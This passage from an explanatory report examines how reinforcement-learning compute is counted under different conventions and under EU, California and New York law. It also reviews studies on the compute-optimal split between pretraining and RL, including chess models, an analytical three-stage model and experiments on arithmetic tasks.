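All three figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. The first covers the training behind one released model, the second covers the compute used over the life of the base model, and the third covers the compute that the latest release required. The second is awkward to publish because it changes with each later release. It would be 13% when the first model came out, 20% after the second release and 26% after the third, even though nobody had trained the first model any further.

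These decisions add up when a developer makes several of them in the same direction:

| Convention | Counted as RL | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on rollouts, no generation | 3.0e23 | 3.75e24 | 8% |
| Generation and updates | 5.0e23 | 3.95e24 | 13% |
| Everything in the RL stage, with mixed text and grader | 8.5e23 | 4.15e24 | 20% |
| Generation, updates, grader and the specialists' RL | 2.2e24 | 5.65e24 | 39% |
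| The same, with pretraining divided among three releases | 2.2e24 | 3.65e24 | 60% |
| All training after pretraining, with the same division | 2.65e24 | 3.65e24 | 73% |

Measuring in GPU-hours instead of FLOPs widens the range further. If utilization is 5% for generation and 40% for everything else, the 13% share in the second row becomes 36%.

The last row is the least defensible as an RL share, because 4.5e23 FLOP of its numerator is next-token prediction, but it is still a fair description of "additional training and RL". The second row is probably the best default for a single model, because it counts only what the RL algorithm needs from that model. However, a developer could move most of its RL into specialist models it never releases, and the second row would include almost none of that compute.

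### How the European Union counts

Regulators have already had to decide some of what counts as training compute, because several laws use it to determine which models they cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward that total.

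The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Developers must include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even for samples they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. A developer who starts from existing weights must also include the compute used to produce them.

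The Commission leaves out compute for evaluations and for experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. It also excludes compute for training distillation teachers and auxiliary models, such as reward models and PPO's value models. It doesn't count compute for generating publicly accessible synthetic data either, because a developer may not be able to tell that data from other public text.

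The guidelines do not mention RL rollouts. Rollouts closely resemble private synthetic data, so the natural reading is that they all count, including those never used in an update. Running a grader probably counts too, because the exclusion for auxiliary models covers only their training. On this reading, the invented run's total is 4.75e24 FLOP, which includes generating the larger model's text and running the grader but not the specialists' RL. RL and grading would make up 15% of that total. If the developer published the synthetic text, the total would fall to 4.15e24 FLOP, even though the model would be the same.

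When a company builds several releases on one base model, the European Commission treats everything the company does after the large pretraining run starts as development of one model. The compute of three releases therefore appears to go into one total, with pretraining counted once. The RL share is then 26%, the same as when the pretraining compute is divided by three.

Under a different test, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3e24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning stays below the limit, and a company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes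 and new training data.

The Commission expected few modifications to reach a third of the original model's training compute when it published the guidelines in July 2025. Cursor claimed to have passed that threshold within seven months. For Composer 2.5, the threshold would be about 2e24 FLOP, a third of Kimi K2.5's estimated compute. Cursor would exceed it even if its actual training compute were a tenth of what it claimed. Nvidia's RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra was far below the threshold, at about 0.4% of the original model's compute.

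The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### California and New York

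California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, includes in that total the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It gives no rules for counting synthetic data, graders or discarded rollouts.

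New York's RAISE Act will use almost the same definition from January 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that later training could push a model over the threshold even if its pretraining did not. The firm advises companies that fine-tune other developers' frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

The National Law Review reports that the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined frontier models to include any model distilled from one using more than $5 million of compute. The amendments of March 2026 removed that clause. A small model that learned mainly from a frontier model's answers now falls outside the definition unless its own training exceeds 1e26 operations.

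### Why a total still needs a boundary

A legislator who sets a threshold on total compute avoids much of the argument about shares, because the total doesn't depend on how the compute is labeled. The invented run totals 3.95e24 FLOP whether mid-training is counted as pretraining or as RL, and however the ordinary text in the RL updates is classified.

The total still depends on which items it includes. For the invented run, it ranges from 3.75e24 FLOP without generation to 6.25e24 with all eight rows. This 1.7-fold range is much smaller than the ninefold range in the shares, but it can matter near a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8e25 FLOP for pretraining and 3e25 for RL, and discards half its rollouts. Its total is 1.1e26, above California's limit. Generation accounts for 1.2e25 of that, and leaving it out gives 9.8e25, just below the limit. California's statute includes "reinforcement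 learning" without qualification, which suggests that generation counts but doesn't settle the point.

Whether generation counts makes a bigger difference under the European test for modifiers. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A rollout supplies the text for an update but does not change any weights, so a company could argue for either including or excluding it. A company might use half as much compute for RL as the original model's training took, with generation accounting for 89% of the RL compute, as in the agent training described earlier. The modification would then be 50% of the original training compute if generation counts, well above the one-third threshold, and 5.5% if it does not.

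Outsiders also can't work back from a reported total to the RL share. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so if a developer reports 4.0e25 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 2.8e25 to 5.2e25. Even if outsiders knew that pretraining took exactly 3.0e25 FLOP, everything after pretraining could be anywhere from 0% to 42% of the true total.

RL also makes it harder to know in advance whether a model will cross a threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Estimating in advance suits pretraining, which developers plan in detail, but an RL run can continue for as long as the rewards keep rising, and the developer may add another for the next release. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year.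 It has to consider whether developers can tell early that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Outsiders usually can't verify from current disclosures how much RL compute was used to train a closed model.

### What a clear disclosure would state

None of these laws requires a developer to publish an RL share. California's transparency reports cover topics such as a model's intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments, but not its compute. European developers must report compute to two significant figures and describe their method when they notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, but the guidelines do not require them to break the figure down by training stage.

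Wilhelm and Kao recommend that researchers publish the total for RL together with separate figures for rollouts, updates and reward models. Their experiments covered only small models and mathematical tasks, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the results. Combined with the Commission's treatment of synthetic data and the source counts that a mixed trainer needs anyway, it suggests a short list. The last column gives a case in which the item would have resolved a dispute or corrected an error:

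| Item | Entry for the invented run | Case it would have clarified |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in two units | Pretraining: 3.0e24 FLOP and 2.1 million GPU-hours; RL: 5.0e23 FLOP and 1.3 million GPU-hours | The equal bars on xAI's slide for Grok 4 |
| RL tokens | 2 trillion generated, 1 trillion used in updates | The early estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 100 times too high |
| Next-token training after pretraining | 1 trillion tokens in mid-training, 0.5 trillion during RL | Cursor's combined 85% for Composer 2.5 |
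| Other models, outside the total | Grader 2.0e23 FLOP; synthetic text 6.0e23; specialists' RL 1.5e24 | DeepSeek-V3.2's "post-training computational budget" |
| History of the base | Pretrained for this release, with all its compute included | Whether Grok 4 reused Grok 3's base |

A reader could use these entries and the number of active parameters to calculate the share under any of the conventions and check the FLOP count against the token count. The developer would not have to defend a single definition of RL.

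Companies may object that token counts and grader sizes reveal too much about their methods. This is a reasonable concern for the second and fourth rows, and SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents it makes them publish. A developer could instead publish a ratio with its unit and a sentence on what it includes, such as "RL took 0.17 times as many FLOP as pretraining, counting all rollouts but no graders or teacher models." This would reveal almost nothing about how the developer trained its model, and it would be more precise than anything OpenAI, xAI or Cursor has published about its RL compute.

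## Experiments on dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

A few researchers have used small models to study what share of training compute should go to RL. The compute-optimal share is the one that produces the best final model for a fixed total budget. Even a complete disclosure from a developer would show only the share it used, not whether that share was a good choice.

Epoch AI's reasoning about training and serving compute, applied to pretraining and RL, gives a simple rule. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *a* points to a model's test score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds *b* points, the best RL share is b / (a + b). With invented values of a = 20 and b = 5, it is 20%. The table shows how much a developer would lose by choosing another share:

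| RL share | Points lost compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

Giving RL anywhere from 10% to 30% of the budget works nearly as well as the best split, but giving it only 1% is much worse. Because results differ so little between 10% and 30%, the exact optimum is hard to locate experimentally, and developers don't need to hit it.

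In practice, *a* and *b* change with the budget. Gains from pretraining shrink as the base model nears the lowest error it can reach, and gains from RL depend on how good the base model is. The experiments are designed to measure these changes.

### Chess models

In July 2026, Shen and colleagues published a study of dividing compute between pretraining and RL. They used chess because varying both stages for a full-sized language model would cost far too much. They pretrained models on the moves of human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them on puzzles with lists of possible continuations, which served as reasoning. Finally, they trained the models with RL on more puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

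The pretraining runs covered ten model sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and used between 6.5e16 and 6.5e19 FLOP each. The RL experiments started from 36 pretrained checkpoints of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. Each checkpoint went through the same SFT and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. Using a later checkpoint gives RL a better starting point but leaves less of the budget for it.

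For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, extra RL couldn't make up for a weak starting model. With a larger budget, the model had already learned most of what it could from pretraining on games, so the remaining compute was more useful for RL. This is the study's firmest result on how to divide compute because it comes directly from measured runs.

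The result applies to pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. The researchers also measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. RL barely raised pass@16 for the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly, while extra pretraining often helped more. A developer whose product can make many attempts and check them might therefore want a lower RL share than one whose product must be right the first time.

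### The joint law and the optimal shares

Shen and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the score after RL from the model's size, its pretraining tokens and its RL compute:

R = f(L) + g × (log10 C − 20)

R is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, L is the base model's error in predicting moves in human games, and C is RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the score the model would reach with 1e20 FLOP of RL. The second adds or subtracts g for each factor of ten above or below that amount. The fitted functions are

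f(L) = 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

g = constant + 0.017 × log10(pretraining tokens) + 0.01 × log10(parameters)

A lower pretraining error therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL, and more pretraining tokens also make the score rise faster during RL. The coefficients in the second line are approximate because they vary with the runs included in the fit. The one for parameters is especially uncertain, ranging from 0.004 to 0.014.

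To test the formula, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when they used the base model's measured error instead of a predicted one. When they left out all runs of the largest model, the error for that model was 4.8 points. The formula therefore predicts well within the tested range but noticeably worse one model size beyond it.

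They used it to compare about 400 ways of splitting each of 260 budgets between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP. The optimal RL share is about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does. A rough calculation from the study's pretraining results puts these budgets near 1e18 and 1e20 FLOP. In terms of *a* and *b*, a tenfold increase in RL is worth about a quarter as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining at the smaller budget, and about two fifths as much at the larger one. As in the invented example, a wide range of splits gives nearly the same score, but that range shifts toward more RL as the budget grows.

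The researchers also checked part of the pattern in mathematics, using a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They applied the same SFT and RL to checkpoints taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Again, checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it. But the researchers didn't calculate an optimal RL share for mathematics, so the figures of 20% and 28% apply only to chess.

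The finding that RL gains little from weakly pretrained checkpoints may depend on the task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL on grade-school math worked for a 1-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion pretraining tokens. From 10 billion tokens, RL alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL. These results don't show that a developer with a fixed budget should stop pretraining so early.

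### Why the law fails at frontier scale

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, but the law has no such limit. Consider a model with 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion pretraining tokens and 1e26 FLOP of RL. Its prediction error would be close to the lowest value in the study's pretraining fit, about 0.41, at which f(L) is 0.68. The largest model in the RL experiments had 680 million parameters and at most about 16 billion pretraining tokens. Going from there to the frontier model raises g by about 0.07:

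3 × 0.017 + 2.2 × 0.01 = 0.07

RL compute of 1e26 FLOP is six factors of ten above the reference amount. Even if the largest chess model had gained nothing from additional RL, so that its g was zero, the law would predict a pass rate of

0.68 + 6 × 0.07 = 1.10

or 110%. Its actual g was positive, so the true prediction is higher still.

The law fails in this way because it is a straight-line approximation to part of an S-shaped curve. Earlier work had found that scores during RL rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. Most of the chess runs were too short to reach the last stage, so the researchers fitted only the rising part. Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough for the researchers to estimate where their scores would level off. These estimates were pass rates between 12% and 47%, with higher rates for better-pretrained models.

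Extrapolating the optimal RL share from the law is just as unreliable. The share rises by about 4 points per factor of ten between the two budgets, so continuing the line from 1e20 to 1e26 FLOP would give about 52%. This is close to the equal split that xAI claimed for Grok 4, but the match is very weak evidence for the extrapolation. At that scale, the law's f(L) has almost reached its maximum while its gains from RL continue without limit, so the formula shifts compute towards RL. If those gains also level off, the optimal share could stop rising or fall.

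Shen and colleagues warn against using the law in this way. They kept their extrapolation close to the observed range, and they say their numbers describe the chess setting and are not predictions for language models.

### A solvable model of three stages

The optimal share does eventually fall in a mathematical model from November 2026. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) at University College London replaced the language model with a network simple enough for equations to describe its learning. The equations closely matched simulations.

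In this model, pretraining learns which directions in noisy data carry a signal. The result is then frozen, so SFT and RL can use only what pretraining found. These two stages train a simple classifier that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, six in the main calculations. During SFT, the classifier receives a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. During RL, it receives a reward only if all six decisions are correct.

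RL starts slowly, as it does with a weak base model, because a classifier that guesses at random gets all six decisions right, and so earns a reward, in only 1.6% of episodes (0.5^6). A classifier that is right 90% of the time on each decision earns a reward in 53% of episodes. SFT can bring the classifier to that level quickly, and RL can then improve it further without being misled by wrong labels.

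The budget constraint, in the study's normalized units, is

5Mα + T × (SFT time + RL time) ≤ total budget

Here α is the amount of pretraining data relative to the number of input dimensions, M is the number of pretraining updates and T is the number of decisions per episode. With M = 1,000 and T = 6, raising α by 1 uses as much of the budget as about 830 units of SFT or RL time. Pretraining also sets the minimum error that SFT or RL can reach. With these settings and a large α, that minimum is about 3.2% divided by the square root of α, so halving it takes four times as much pretraining data.

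Patel and colleagues looked for the split that gave the highest accuracy at each budget. Pretraining received the largest share. When 20% of the SFT labels were wrong, RL's share first rose and then fell as the total budget grew. RL's best share was larger when the labels were noisier, because the noise made SFT less useful.

The decline occurs because, in the model, a longer SFT stage shortens the slow start of RL and raises its final accuracy. For a given level of pretraining, SFT's share of the budget for the later stages should therefore rise as that budget grows.

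### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, pretraining gets most of the compute at the budgets tested. As the budget grows, RL's share rises throughout the tested range in chess, but rises and then falls in the mathematical model.

Both results could be right if the chess experiments covered only the rising part of the curve, before the equivalent of the turning point. There is no way to tell whether they did, because the chess budgets are measured in FLOP for real transformers and the other study's in units for a linear network.

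If the disagreement is real, the treatment of SFT is the most likely cause. Shen and colleagues used the same SFT recipe for every run, so SFT's share of compute couldn't grow with the budget. Patel and colleagues varied the split between SFT and RL, and SFT's share rose again at high budgets. A chess experiment with several lengths of SFT would test this directly.

The mathematical model freezes the result of pretraining, so RL can't recover any signal that pretraining missed, and only more pretraining lowers the minimum error. In chess, as in real language models, RL changes all the weights and may repair some weaknesses of the base model. Freezing therefore probably makes pretraining look more valuable than it is. Using 1,000 pretraining updates might do the same, since with 100 updates the same amount of pretraining data would take a tenth as much compute.

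Another difference is that RL in the mathematical model can only approach the limit set by pretraining, whereas the chess law has no limit. This can't explain the rise from 5% to 32% in the measured chess runs, but it could explain why the fitted law never shows a decline.

The amount of compute assumed for RL is an unlikely explanation. Patel and colleagues assume that an episode of RL uses as much compute as an episode of SFT. In the chess study, an RL token took 10 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for a pretraining or SFT token. Assuming more compute per RL episode in the mathematical model would probably lower RL's best share, but there is no obvious reason it would remove the decline.

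### Mid-training against RL

In December 2025, Zhang and colleagues studied a narrower choice, how to divide a budget between mid-training and RL after pretraining. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, each of which took 2 to 10 operations to solve. The later training used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations, and its budget ranged from about 1 billion to 20 billion tokens. RL received 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of this budget. They counted each RL token as 1.67 mid-training tokens, based on its FLOP.

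The best division depended on the difficulty of the problems and the number of attempts allowed. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, the model had the highest pass@1 when RL received 20% of the budget, whatever the budget's size. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than any in its training, 80% was best. When the researchers counted one of these harder problems as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeded, 80% was still best at a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, but 100% was best at 8.4 billion and above.

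These percentages leave out pretraining. Including it gives much lower RL shares:

| Budget after pretraining | RL share of all training if RL gets 20% of that budget | If RL gets 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 billion tokens | 2% | 8% |
| 4.2 billion tokens | 6% | 24% |
| 20 billion tokens | 13% | 53% |

The last column may not give the optimal shares for training as a whole, because the researchers never varied the amount of pretraining. A model with more pretraining and less of everything else might have done better. The researchers also used artificial problems and a tiny model.

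The study suggests that no single RL share is best for every purpose. A developer would use mostly mid-training to get reliable answers to problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, and mostly RL to make progress on much harder ones. In separate tests, RL stopped improving the model when the training problems were too easy or too hard, so a lower RL share would make sense for a developer without problems of suitable difficulty.

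### Could the rise in RL have been rational?

In the chess study, a hundredfold increase in the total budget raised RL's optimal share by only 8 percentage points when the developer could also choose a larger model. At that rate, the roughly fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute would add about 3 points a year. Larger budgets alone are therefore a poor explanation for the rise in RL's actual share from around 1% in 2024 to 10% or more at some developers in 2025.

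The experiments explain more about RL's share of compute if a developer keeps its model size fixed. The optimal RL share for the 20-million-parameter chess model rose by 27 percentage points. OpenAI reportedly built o1 and o3 on the same base model. A company that does this can spend a growing budget only on more pretraining of that model or on later training.

A better explanation is probably that RL itself became more useful. When rewards came from unreliable models of human preference, more RL soon stopped helping, so *b* was small. If a tenfold increase in pretraining added 20 points and a tenfold increase in RL added only 0.2, the best RL share would have been 1%. If checkable tasks then raised the gain from RL to 5 points, the best share would have risen to 20% with no change in the budget. Developers could therefore have been right both to use very little RL in 2023 and to increase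 it quickly afterwards. None of the three studies tested this change, because all used exact rewards from the start.

The best RL share also depends on which resource is scarce. Shen and colleagues optimized FLOP, but report that 2,000 RL steps for the 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. Even if every answer ran to the length limit, the chips worked at only about 1% of their peak rate. If pretraining ran at 20% of peak, RL that used 20% of the FLOP would take 83% of the GPU-hours. A developer short of chips should instead devote *b* / (*a* + *b*) of its chip time to RL if *a* and *b* are constant, whatever the speed of each stage. If that fraction is 20% and RL runs at a third of pretraining's speed, RL's best share of FLOP is only 8%.

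Developers have other costs that the experiments leave out. Companies pay for new RL tasks, but the chess puzzles were free and Patel and colleagues excluded the cost of labels. A company may also build several releases on one base model and has to serve them to customers, whereas each experiment trained one model for one purpose.

Nobody can infer a company's actual RL share from the optimal share. The experiments make it plausible that a well-informed developer would raise its RL share from 1% to 20% or more, so a company's claim to have done so isn't absurd. But a company's share could be below the optimum because it lacked good tasks, or above it because it overestimated what RL would achieve, and outsiders couldn't tell which without the company's records.
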